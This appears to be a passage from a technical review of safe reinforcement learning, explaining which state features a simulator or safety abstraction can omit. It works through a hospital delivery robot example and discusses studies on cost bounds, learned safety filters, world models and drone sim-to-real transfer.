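A simulator without wetness may not even get the average collision rate right. To reproduce 0.029, it would have to choose wet or dry once per delivery and keep that choice throughout, which means including wetness as a hidden variable. A simulator that made a new random draw at every step, as in the earlier braking example, would greatly underestimate the collision rate.

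If the simulator includes wetness and the policy can observe it, the robot can learn to brake late on dry floors and early on wet ones. If early braking reduces the probability on wet floors to 0.01, the overall probability is 0.01 in every hospital, regardless of how often the floors are wet.

Schmidt and colleagues prove more generally that averaging over merged states can underestimate or overestimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. One alternative they examine is to record the lowest and highest probability of each transition among the merged states. The true probability of reaching an unsafe state then lies between the merged model's best and worst cases. (Another alternative, in which an imaginary opponent picks one of the merged states, gives the same kind of guarantee and did best in their tests.) Treating each delivery as one transition gives a range of 0.01 to 0.2 for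 late braking. An engineer who compared the upper end with the limit would reject the policy regardless of the share of wet floors.

With such ranges the simulator can leave out wetness, but the robot then has to behave everywhere as though the floor were wet. Somebody still has to find out how the robot brakes on wet floors, since otherwise the upper end of the range would be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related condition for models whose probabilities are uncertain. It builds a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, on an abstraction that merges states only if they have the same set of possible transition probabilities.

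### Safe, but not the best safe policy

A feature that safety does not require may still be valuable for the task. Simão and colleagues illustrate this with a CMDP of six states and two features, x and y. The feature x counts the steps, and y is either 0 or 1. After the first step, y is 0 with probability p = 0.9. The agent then chooses between two actions:

| Action | If y = 0 (probability 0.9) | If y = 1 (probability 0.1) |
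|---|---|---|
| a | Reward 1, cost 1 | Reward 0, cost 1 |
| b | Reward 0, cost 0 | Reward 1, cost 0 |

The expected cost must not exceed 0.1. Action a costs 1 whatever the value of y, so the ancestor rule drops y. A policy that cannot observe y may choose a with probability 0.1 at most. It then earns

$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9=0.18 .$$

A policy that observes y can do better. When y is 1, it always chooses b, which earns the reward at no cost. That leaves the whole cost limit for the case y = 0, where it can choose a with probability 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. Its expected cost is still 0.1, and it earns

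$$0.9\times\tfrac{1}{9}+0.1\times 1=0.20 .$$

The better policy is safe only if the agent knows p. If the agent believes that p is 0.8, it will choose a with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 when y is 0. Since y is 0 in 90% of cases, the true expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which is above the limit. The policy that ignores y avoids this error because its cost doesn't depend on p.

So y is irrelevant to safety only as long as the policy doesn't respond to it. The same is true of the goal room. Once a student policy heads for particular rooms, its collision rate depends on where those rooms are and how often it has to go to them.

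### Learning without breaking the limit

The algorithm in *AlwaysSafe* uses both kinds of policy. Its agent learns directly in the target environment, whereas the guide-and-student method first trains a policy in a simulator. The agent must respect the limit from the first episode. It starts with an exact model of the safety-relevant features, but it doesn't know the rewards or the rest of the dynamics.

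The agent uses its experience to build an uncertainty set, which contains all the dynamics that are still plausible. Before each episode, it computes a policy that uses every feature and calculates the policy's highest expected cost under any dynamics in the set. If that cost is within the limit, the agent runs the policy. Otherwise, it falls back on a policy that uses only the safety-relevant features. Instead of falling back immediately, a refined version lowers the limit used for planning, computes a new policy and repeats the test until a policy passes or no policy can meet the lowered limit.

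Simão and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small tasks and averaged the results of 100 runs. They compared it with OptCMDP, which has no safety model and plans for the most favourable plausible dynamics. They also compared it with a method that had the safety model but skipped the worst-case test.

In the first task, an agent moves around three states for six steps. Each move earns a reward equal to the number of the current state and adds 1 to the safety cost, which is limited to 3. Since the cost depends only on the action, the safety model needs only one state. Every version of the new algorithm stayed within the limit, but only the refined one found the best safe policy. OptCMDP broke the limit and so earned more than any safe policy can.

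The second task was the six-state example. The method without the worst-case test was unsafe because it planned with the lowest plausible value of p. The basic version of the new algorithm never switched from its fallback policy because the best policy has a cost equal to the limit, so any uncertainty about p puts its worst-case cost above the limit. When Simão and colleagues gave the basic version a fixed safety margin of 10%, it switched to the full-feature policy after about 500 episodes but earned slightly less than the optimum. The refined version reached the optimum without exceeding the limit.

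In the third task, the agent crosses a grid of four rows and six columns beside a cliff. A fall gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Cells next to the cliff have a cost of 2, and those one row further away have a cost of 1. The cost depends on the agent's position, so the rule keeps both coordinates and φ merges no states. The new algorithm again stayed within the cost limit, while OptCMDP exceeded it for hundreds of episodes. The new algorithm also lost less reward while learning, because the costs kept it away from the cliff.

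The cliff result provides little evidence about dropping features, because φ merged nothing and the "safety model" therefore contained the complete dynamics and costs of the grid. The new algorithm only had to learn the rewards, while OptCMDP also had to learn the dynamics and costs.

Simão and colleagues prove that the algorithm never breaks the limit, with a probability the designer can choose, as long as the uncertainty set is wide enough. But the supplement shows that the experiments used narrower sets than the proof requires. This doesn't affect the fallback policy, whose safety doesn't depend on the uncertainty set. For the other policies, the runs are evidence that the method works in practice, but they don't test the guarantee.

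The algorithm depends most heavily on starting with an exact safety model. Simão and colleagues consider this reasonable because nobody should deploy a learning agent without thoroughly understanding its safety. They give the example of a robot arm that may overheat, where the model could simply count how often the motor has run in the past hour. An exact model seems plausible for a factory arm, but it is much harder to build for a hospital corridor, where it would have to predict how people walk.

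### How control engineers work with smaller models

Control engineers face a similar problem. The state of a seven-joint robot arm has fourteen dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, which is too many for an exhaustive safety check. Engineers therefore design a safe controller on a smaller model and transfer it to the full system.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Transferable and Persistently Feasible Safe Control for High Dimensional Systems*, consider an arm that holds a drill near a person. The small model contains only the distance between drill and person and its rate of change. These don't determine whether the arm can avoid a collision, because the same distance and rate can occur in many poses, and in some of them, such as with the arm fully stretched, the arm cannot accelerate the drill away from the person. The small model would then prescribe an evasive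 movement that the arm cannot perform.

One remedy is to allow only commands that the full system can carry out in every state the abstraction merges. This works fairly well for the hospital robot. It can decelerate at about 1.5 metres per second squared on a wet floor and about 5.9 on a dry one, so a policy that never commands more than 1.5 can ignore wetness. However, the robot then has to start braking at least 76 centimetres from a person, whether the floor is wet or dry. The remedy is useless for the arm, which in some poses cannot accelerate at all in the direction that matters.

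Wei and colleagues instead add one number, M, to the small model. M is the largest acceleration the arm can produce in either direction in its current pose. It plays the same role as wetness does for the delivery robot, since the safety requirement is only about distance but M determines how quickly that distance can change. The hospital simulator could even replace wetness with maximum braking deceleration, which would also account for worn tyres and spilled oil, provided the robot can measure this deceleration.

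The controller keeps a danger score below zero. The score rises as the drill gets closer, as it approaches faster, and as M gets smaller, and a constant k sets the weight on approach speed. The safety argument requires that whenever the score reaches zero, the arm can move in a way that lowers it. For the argument to carry over from the small model to the full system, both must have the same safety requirement, the small model may use only accelerations that the arm can produce, and the designer must have correct bounds on how small M can get and how fast it can change.

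Wei and colleagues estimated these bounds from 100,000 random samples, which took 14 hours. The guarantee is statistical, with 99.99% confidence that a suitable movement exists in at least 99.99% of states. In simulation, they ran 100 random scenarios on each of five arms, which differed in tools or number of working joints, and recorded no collisions. Zero collisions in 500 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.6%. They also ran the controller on a real arm with a drill and then a bat. The controller let the arm work closer to a person than the usual method, which surrounds every possible tool with one large sphere.

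The guarantee does not transfer automatically between arms. The design formula requires k to be at least 133 for the seven-joint arm and about 400 for the five-joint arm, based on its measured bounds. Although the five-joint arm had no collisions in its 100 scenarios, a guarantee for all five arms would require the designer to plan for the least agile one from the start.

Another approach is to have a second controller handle the omitted feature. A drone moves sideways by tilting, so its tilt affects its speed, which affects its position. By the ancestor rule, a simulator for avoiding walls must therefore contain the tilt and how it changes. Control engineers often use a smaller model in which the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly, and rely on a fast low-level controller to make this nearly true. According to the theory summarised in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions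 for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025), the full drone is safe if it follows the small model's commands "well enough".

*Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms* (Ames, Moeller and colleagues, 2026) gives precise conditions under which safety in the small model guarantees safety in the full system. The low-level controller must reduce its tracking error, the difference between commanded and actual motion, faster than the safety controller allows the safety margin to shrink. The system must also start with a margin large enough for its initial tracking error, and the closer the two rates are, the larger that margin must be. The guarantee therefore excludes some starting states that are safe in the small model.

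These results concern controllers that engineers design by hand. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, prove a similar result for learned policies. They train a policy on the small model so that it stays in the safe region for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. On the full system, the probability is at least

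$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

e₀ is the initial tracking error, and D is an upper bound on how much the policy's commands change over the run. Each change in the command adds to the error in proportion to β, and a fraction α of the error remains after each step. L measures how strongly a tilt error affects where the drone goes next.

The two models must start with the same positions and speeds, and they must produce the same motion whenever the actual tilt equals the commanded tilt. The drone's position and speed must also not affect how its tilt changes. A gust near a wall that tips the drone over would violate this last assumption.

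The bound can easily become too weak to be useful. If α = 0.9 and L = 1, the fraction in front of the bracket is 10, so e₀ + βD must be below 0.0025 to keep the loss of safety under 2.5 percentage points. Rabiei and colleagues point out that a designer can compensate by training with a smaller δ, but this helps only if the last term is small.

One experiment tested the idea on a simulated drone that had to reach a point on the edge of its safe region, with 100 flights for each setting of the low-level controller. The drone left the safe region only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which also had the largest tracking errors. This supports the general claim that good tracking preserves safety, but it does not test the bound. The proof assumes that a small error in tilt causes only a small change in the probabilities of the next state, which is true when there is random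 noise. The equations for the simulated drone contain no noise, so even a tiny error leads with certainty to a different next state, and no finite L satisfies the assumption.

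## Why is it hard to specify which observations can be ignored?

Applying the ancestor rule requires already knowing which features influence which others, and the control engineers' guarantees also depend on such knowledge. Engineers often use reinforcement learning because they lack it. For example, if they could specify what happens in a hospital corridor, they would have less need for a robot that learns.

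### The designer must already know what causes what

To leave a feature out, a designer has to be sure that it never influences a feature the simulator keeps, in any state and under any action. This is harder than showing that a feature matters, which takes only one example, such as a skid on a wet floor. Even a thousand uneventful deliveries don't show that the weight of a robot's load is irrelevant, because weight may matter only when the robot brakes hard on a ramp. A robot that drove cautiously while collecting the data may never have done that.

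Simão and colleagues again reply that deployment requires this knowledge anyway. Without it, the agent would have to explore at random, which is unacceptable where mistakes are dangerous. They also think this knowledge is often easy to get. For example, an expert can mark the stairs on a mobile robot's map without knowing where the robot will have to go.

Requiring designers to understand which features matter for safety before deployment is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help them recognise when their understanding is incomplete. Engineers surveying a hospital are likely to notice the stairs, which are a familiar hazard and stay in one place. But if they survey only in the afternoon and the cleaners mop at six in the morning, their list of relevant features will look complete without wetness. Simão and colleagues expect their algorithm to remain useful when the safety model is only partly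 known, but they leave testing it with an approximate model to future work.

### Harm can depend on the past, or on something nobody records

In a CMDP, each cost depends only on the current state and action. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, point out that this fails when the state is not detailed enough. For example, the motor in the robot arm that may overheat can look the same in its first minute of use as in its sixtieth. The designer can fix this by adding a measure of the motor's recent use to the state, but only if they know that motors heat up.

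*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested the effect of an unrecorded variable on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A safety filter, which overrides the planned action when it predicts a violation, learned from recordings of the task. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary camera, but lifted it every time with an infrared camera as well. The paper calls a gap like this an "unknown unknown". An engineer who lists temperature as a variable can at least estimate it and allow for the uncertainty, but a model that learns its own variables from colour images may have no variable for temperature.

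Remembering everything that the sensors recorded doesn't always help. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) simulates a pole balanced on a cart that must stay on a four-metre track. If the controller observes the pole but not the cart, two runs can produce identical observations and commands from start to finish, although one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other leaves the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. A monitor that receives only those observations and commands can't tell the runs apart. Even perfect predictions of the pole's motion would give no warning that the cart was about to leave the track.

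### Relevance changes with the setting

The same feature can be harmless to omit in one place and dangerous to omit in another. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian analyse a system of two variables that shows how little has to change. It can stand for a motor whose load the simulator records and whose heat it leaves out. Heat builds up in proportion to the load and drains away at a cooling rate a, and the safety margin is

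$$h = (1-\text{load}) - 0.5\times\text{heat}.$$

At a constant load of 0.5, the heat settles at 0.5/a, so the margin settles at 0.5 − 0.25/a. A simulator without heat gives a margin of 0.5 regardless of a. If a is above 0.5, the simulator overstates the margin, but the real margin stays positive and the motor is safe. If a is below 0.5, the motor eventually overheats. A designer who had tested the robot in a cool building could reasonably conclude that heat doesn't matter, even though the motor could overheat in a warmer building.

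The safety constraints may also change. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, note that current methods adapt poorly when moving obstacles or a new environment change the cost function. They keep the costs in a separate matrix of weights, which engineers can refit without retraining the rest of the network. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the constraint while the robot is running, using an image of the situation to avoid. During training, any recorded image may serve as the constraint. It is hard to tell which features a designer could safely drop from such a system, because a later constraint may depend on any of them.

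### The cost may leave out a harm

The rules for choosing φ, like the definition of safety, cover only the harms that the cost records. Low and Kumar argue that costs are no easier to specify than rewards, which are known for producing unintended behaviour.

Suppose the hospital robot's motor wakes patients at night. The cost counts only collisions, so the ancestor rule keeps distance, speed and wetness, and drops the time of day. The simulator then has no cost for noise and no variable that could show when noise is harmful. More testing in that simulator cannot reveal the problem. A proof that φ satisfies its condition cannot reveal it either, because the condition holds for the cost that the hospital wrote down, which omits noise.

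### How wrong may φ be?

These difficulties would matter less if small mistakes in φ had small consequences. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) proves that the loss of reward from merging nearly identical states is bounded. The same kind of argument works for costs.

Suppose that merged states differ by at most ε_c in immediate cost, and that their probabilities of reaching each merged state next differ by at most ε_p in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the two states' probabilities for any set of outcomes. Suppose also that each cost lies between 0 and c_max, and that the simulator is again a weighted average of the real world. Let E be the largest difference between the cost return in the simulator and in the real world for any policy that acts through φ.

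The first step contributes at most ε_c to this difference. After it, the simulated and the real robot may be in different merged states. Since every cost return lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), a difference of ε_p in the probabilities changes the expected future cost by at most ε_p·c_max/(1 − γ). If both robots are in the same merged state, their cost returns still differ by at most E. Everything after the first step counts for less by the factor γ, so

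$$E \;\le\; \varepsilon_c+\gamma E+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma},
\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad
E \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_c}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If both errors are zero, so is E, and the exact result returns. But the square in the last denominator makes the bound grow quickly. Take γ = 0.99, c_max = 1, no error in the immediate costs, and an error of one in a thousand in the probabilities:

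$$E\le \frac{0.99\times 0.001}{0.01^2}=9.9 .$$

Two of the three Safety Gym tasks described earlier had cost limits of 5 and 8. This bound does not guarantee that even a policy with zero cost in simulation would stay within either limit in the real world.

The comparison is slightly inexact because the costs in those experiments seem to be undiscounted. Without discounting, an error of 0.001 per step could add as much as about 368 over a 1,000-step episode. Over the six steps of the first task in *AlwaysSafe*, which had a limit of 3, the same error could add at most 0.015. A slightly wrong φ therefore matters much less in short tasks than in long ones.

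Part of the 9.9 comes from a loose derivation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual argument charges for the error in the probabilities afresh at every step, as though the simulated and the real robot could part ways again after they had already parted. Removing this double counting (and keeping ε_c at zero) gives

$$E\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_p)\big)},$$

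which is 9.0 in the example. The correction matters more for larger errors. With ε_p = 0.01 the bound falls from 99 to about 50, where 100 is the most that any policy could incur.

Lobel and Parr also prove, with a two-state example, that no better bound is possible in general. When the example is translated into costs, the simulated robot stays in a harmless state forever, while the real robot has a 0.001 chance at each step of entering a state that costs 1 at every step from then on. The real robot's cost return is 9.0. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that progress has to come from training simulators differently, because tighter analysis cannot improve the bound.

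A delivery robot would match this example only if it could pin somebody against a wall and never back away. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the future cost cannot exceed 1, and the same reasoning gives a bound of about 0.09. This is a hundred times smaller but still exceeds the hospital's stricter limit of 0.05 collisions per delivery.

Total variation can also be large when the physical difference is trivial. Suppose a slightly worn tyre leaves the robot moving at 1.381 metres per second after a braking step instead of 1.380. Without noise these are different states, as in the drone experiment, so ε_p is 1 and even the tight bound is 99. A small bound guarantees safety within that margin, but a large one provides no guarantee and no information about how the robot will behave, so this result doesn't show that worn tyres are dangerous.

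Establishing a small bound by experiment takes many trials. If the hospital trains against a limit of 0.08 and enforces 0.1, it can tolerate an error of 0.02. If collisions end the episode, ε_p must then be below about 0.0002. To be 95% confident that even one kind of slip is rarer than that, engineers would need about 15,000 trials without a slip for each kind of situation in which φ merges states.

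### Learning the abstraction from accidents

If designers can't specify which differences matter for safety, an agent may be able to learn them. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) describes an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and builds a safety abstraction from its own experience. The agent alternates between acting in the target environment and practising in small simulators based on what has gone wrong.

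The abstraction consists of boxes in a space whose coordinates are the values of a state's features. An algorithm looks for the fewest boxes that cover every unsafe state the agent has visited. A box may also contain some safe states, up to 5% of them in most of the experiments. This errs on the side of caution, since no state that proved unsafe may count as safe. When the agent has an accident in a region that had seemed safe, the algorithm splits the region and puts a new box around the accident. It then merges neighbouring regions that have the same label and lead to other regions with nearly the same probabilities. This leaves large regions where nothing dangerous happens and small ones near the hazards.

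While the agent acts, a statistical test tracks how often its episodes end in an unsafe state. If the evidence suggests that the probability of an unsafe ending exceeds a chosen limit, the agent stops and the practice phase begins. An optimiser searches the abstraction for a counterexample, the smallest set of regions and actions through which the agent would still exceed the limit. It favours actions that the agent currently rates highly, since the agent is most likely to take them. It then rules out parts of that solution and searches again, which yields a varied set of counterexamples, between 6 and 21 per practice phase on average.

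Each counterexample becomes a small simulator. The agent moves through it by replaying matching transitions from its own records, and receives a penalty when it reaches an unsafe region. The penalty lowers the agent's estimate of the value of the actions that led there but doesn't forbid them, so the agent can still return to a region that the boxes wrongly mark as unsafe. Finding one counterexample took between 0.08 and 3.9 seconds on average on a laptop.

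Ji and Filieri ran the method ten times in each of four simulated environments. They compared it with standard learners and, where possible, with a learner whose rewards encourage it to satisfy a logical formula. The table gives the share of episodes that were safe:

| Environment | States | Regions | Standard learner | Logic-guided learner | Ji and Filieri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3,200 | 30 | 29.9% | 38.7% | 57.2% |
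| Slippery frozen lake | 64 | 50 | 33.9% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Grid with continuous positions | Infinite | 41 | 54.8% | – | 68.7% |
| Mars rover | Infinite | 149 | 68.1% | – | 77.5% |

In the paper's results, unsafe episodes fell by an average of about 29% compared with the standard learners and about 19% compared with the logic-guided one. The abstract reports 40.3% and 29.1% fewer violations, but those percentages are the average relative increases in safe episodes. The improvement is still useful, and reward fell only slightly except on the Mars map, where the agent earned 0.86 against the standard learner's 0.95.

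The absolute failure rates are far higher than a hospital could accept. More than half of the episodes on the frozen lake ended in a hole, because the agent discovers an unsafe state only by entering it. The method initially treats the whole environment as safe, and its guarantee about boxes covers only states the agent has explored. The agent has no box, counterexample or practice simulator for a hazard it has not yet met. Ji and Filieri prove that the agent will eventually reach every reachable unsafe state, but in a corridor full of patients, reaching those states could injure people.

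The boxes also depend on which features engineers chose to record. Ji and Filieri assume that an unsafe state is always unsafe. If the delivery robot recorded its position but not whether the floor was wet, one accident on a wet morning would put a box around that stretch of corridor, and the robot would learn to avoid it on dry days too. The abstraction groups the values of recorded features, so it cannot detect that a feature is missing.

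### Learning constraints that depend on history

Low and Kumar address harm that builds up over time. They assume that a person or a program can recognise an unsafe run, even if neither can express the danger as a cost per step. They train a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next, on runs labelled safe or unsafe. At each step the network outputs the logarithm of a probability that the run is still safe, and the sum over all steps is its safety score for the run. The policy receives the network's summary along with the current state, so the network in effect adds a learned feature to the state.

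The researchers tested this on simulated walking and driving robots. One robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. Others could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The target was for 90% of runs to comply, but neither the network nor the policy was given these rules. The policies learned to follow them while still earning good rewards. Policies without access to the summary did worse in three tasks but reasonably well in most of the others, perhaps because the current state often contains some information about earlier ones.

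The network classified runs correctly 97% to 99% of the time, but it used about 400,000 runs per task. An agent learning without any safety constraint produced these runs, and a script with access to the true rule labelled them. Both the runs and the labels would be hard to obtain outside a simulator. Memory also can help only with harms that leave some trace in the recorded observations, and the cart on its track left none.

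### Grouping states to predict accidents

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned abstraction to warn of accidents rather than to train the policy. Its monitor groups two states together if the agent's estimate of future reward for each action is about the same in both. A standard machine-learning model then learns from labelled test runs which groups tend to precede a violation. On three benchmark problems, the monitor accurately predicted violations about halfway through an episode.

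The monitor is convenient for testers because it needs no access to the agent's internals beyond these estimates. It merges two states because the agent regards them as equivalent, which can be dangerous when the agent is mistaken. If the delivery robot has never learned that wet floors are slippery, it expects the same reward on a wet floor as on a dry one. The monitor will then merge the two states, and it can give an early warning only if something else about the run differs.

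### Representations that keep what safety needs

Most recent work on the problem concerns world models. These are neural networks that compress observations, often camera images, into a short list of numbers and learn to predict how those numbers will change. The compression is a learned φ. Training usually rewards accurate prediction, but the numbers that are easiest to predict may not include the ones safety depends on.

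Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian measured this on the cart and pole. They trained 30 networks to compress the system's four variables into two numbers, predict how those numbers change, and imitate a good controller. They trained 30 more that also had to keep the cart's position recoverable from the two numbers. Among states that a network merges, this extra requirement reduced the median estimated variation in safety from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the centre of the track and 0 its edge. The improvement did not show up in the error in predicting the two numbers, which was if anything larger in the second set.

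In tests, all but one of the 60 networks kept the cart on the track, with or without the extra requirement. But the estimated bound left some region of guaranteed safety for 29 of the 30 networks with the requirement, and for none of the others. To write that requirement, however, the researchers had to know that the cart's position was what mattered.

In the wax experiment, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used an extra sensor only during training. Their network received colour images and had to reproduce the infrared images as well. At deployment, with the colour camera alone, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the robot with an infrared camera. The network had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it could not measure how hot the wax was.

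In a second task, calibration made a safety filter that lacked touch information about as safe as one that had it, but the filter without it blocked most harmless movements too. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it had to avoid spilling. With only a colour camera, the world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the movements that then caused one. The researchers used recorded spills to adjust the filter's threshold so that it should let through about 12% of dangerous movements. Afterwards, the camera-only filter and the filter with an added touch sensor each allowed a spill in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials, while the camera-only filter, which couldn't detect the weight of the rice, allowed it in 18%.

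*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives engineers a way to calculate this conservatism from labelled data. The method divides the compressed states and the actions into cells and computes the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of safe actions to refuse every recorded hazard. Suppose φ drops wetness, and braking half a metre from a person is safe on dry floors and unsafe on wet ones. All these transitions fall into one cell, so the overlap for this manoeuvre is 100%, and the filter has to refuse late braking on dry floors too.

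The paper compares three designs on a simulated navigation task: a safety classifier trained on top of a finished world model, a world model trained with the safety labels included, and a separate network trained on the safety labels alone. The separate network had the lowest overlap. When the filters were calibrated to miss hazards at the same rate, its filter refused the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals with it.

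Other work also finds that an agent benefits from features chosen with safety in mind. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water. Without safety information, it soon rated every square as bad and moved back and forth between two of them. When its input also included its distance from the nearest water, it explored much more of the island. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that estimating rewards and costs from a learned representation, instead of the raw state, improved task performance and safety on some Safety Gym tasks.

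An engineer still needs to check whether such a representation is good enough. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) proposes an audit that separates errors due to missing information from errors due to poor fitting. The audit takes the full state as an input, so it can detect what a network discarded but not what the engineers never measured. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove that the separate safety network has the same limit. It can recover information that the world model discarded, but only if that information was in the observations.

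## Does it help to show the policy less, so that the simulator and the world look alike?

In the wax and cart experiments, the danger was that a policy would lack information it needed to stay safe. Engineers still have a good reason to withhold some information. Simulated camera images never look quite like real ones, and a policy trained on them may react to details that differ, such as the texture of a wall. A policy that receives only what looks the same in both places has a smaller observation gap. But an observation the engineers withhold may be the only warning of a hazard.

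### Flying on feature tracks

In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a drone entirely in a simulator to fly loops, barrel rolls and flips with accelerations of up to three times that of gravity. A conventional controller flew the manoeuvres using the drone's exact position, speed and orientation. A neural network learned to imitate the controller's commands using only the planned flight path and the drone's own sensors.

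A standard vision program finds distinctive points in each camera image, such as corners, and follows them from frame to frame. The network receives 40 of these feature tracks at a time instead of the image itself. Each track gives the point's position in the image, how far it has moved and how long the program has followed it. These numbers depend mainly on the shape of the surroundings and the drone's motion, and much less on surface appearance, which is harder to simulate.

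Kaufmann and colleagues support this choice with two lemmas. The first limits how much worse a policy can do in the real world than in the simulator, assuming that the drone moves in the same way in both:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\;\le\; C\,K\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(M,L)\big].$$

J measures how far the drone strays from its planned path, so lower is better. M and L are the distributions of sensor readings that a given state produces in the real world and in the simulator. D_W is the Wasserstein distance between them, the smallest average shift that would turn the simulated readings into the real ones. 𝔼 averages over the states the drone visits in the real world. K limits how strongly the policy's commands can change when a reading changes, and C converts differences in commands into differences in J.

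The second lemma concerns a function f that processes the readings before the policy receives them, as the vision program does. If f does not move the simulated and real readings further apart, then according to the lemma, a policy using f has a smaller gap than one using the raw readings.

This doesn't strictly follow, because the first lemma only gives an upper bound on each policy's gap, and the policy with the smaller upper bound may still have the larger gap. K can also change. If f divides every reading by 1,000, the distance between simulated and real readings shrinks by the same factor, but a policy that multiplies its inputs by 1,000 behaves exactly as before. Its K is 1,000 times larger and its gap is unchanged. The lemmas explain why feature tracks might help, but the evidence that they do comes from the flights.

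In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues tested two networks on the Matty Flip, a backwards loop that follows a half turn. One network received feature tracks and the other received raw images. In the scene used for training, the feature-track network succeeded in all ten runs and the image network in eight. When the background changed, the feature-track network still succeeded every time, but the image network always failed. The training scene never varied, however, so randomising its appearance might have helped the image network.

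The researchers then flew a real drone without any further training. It completed all 30 flights, ten for each of three manoeuvres, without the safety pilot intervening. Thirty successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. A version of the policy with motion sensors but no feature tracks completed 29 of 30. These flights show that the policy transferred, but they provide little evidence about the value of feature tracks, because motion sensors alone were nearly sufficient. The researchers did not fly the image-based network on the real drone.

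### A policy that sees nothing

If we went by the lemmas alone, we would discard every reading. If f replaces every reading with zero, simulated and real readings are identical, and the upper bound on the gap is zero. As long as the physics is the same, such a policy does exactly as well in the world as in the simulator, but it may do terribly in both.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested something close to this in simulation, by giving one network the planned path and no sensor readings at all. The table shows how often each network finished without hitting anything, over 20 runs:

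| What the network receives | Power Loop | Barrel Roll | Matty Flip | All three in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path only | 20% | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Path and feature tracks | 30% | 85% | 20% | 0% |
| Path and motion sensors | 100% | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| Path, feature tracks and motion sensors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The barrel roll is only an apparent exception, because the network without sensors strayed almost five metres from its planned path on average. It had room to do so in a simulated flying space 70 metres wide, but it would have hit a wall in a hospital corridor.

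Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, prove a limit on what any policy can achieve with a given sensor, however engineers train it and however much computing power it has. For a task with a single decision and a reward between 0 and 1, the limit depends on two numbers. R₀ is the best expected reward without any sensor, and I is the mutual information between the sensor reading and the state, which measures how much the reading reveals. With a sensor, the expected reward cannot exceed the largest p for which

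$$p\ln\frac{p}{R_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-R_0}\;\le\; I .$$

Suppose a person is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a corridor, and a robot must choose a side to pass on without stopping. It earns a reward of 1 if it avoids a collision. Without a sensor, R₀ is 0.5, I is 0, and the limit is 0.5. A sensor that reports the correct side 90% of the time has an I of about 0.37, which gives a limit of 0.9, so any policy using this sensor will hit the person in at least one encounter in ten on average.

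Processing a sensor reading cannot add information about the state. If the processing discards some of that information to make the simulator and the world look alike, it may also lower the best result any policy can achieve. How much this matters depends on the task. As Majumdar and colleagues point out, a robot needs very little from its sensors if the same sequence of actions always avoids the obstacles.

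For safety, it also matters whether the engineers hide a feature only from the policy or remove it from the simulator too. Suppose the simulator contains wet floors but the policy cannot observe wetness. Late braking then causes simulated collisions, and if the cost limit is strict enough, the policy learns to brake early on every floor, which is slow but safe. If the simulator has no wet floors either, the two environments may look exactly alike to the policy, but the machine will still slide into people on the real ward. The lemmas do not cover this case because they assume that the machine moves the same way in the simulator and on the ward.

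In a short follow-up, *Abstraction*, Loquercio and Scaramuzza (2021) call how to choose f the main open question and describe two approaches. One is to learn f together with the policy, as they did for drone racing. This took many varied simulated scenes, and expensive real-world trial and error to decide how much to vary them. The other is to design f by hand, which makes training simpler but may discard useful information.

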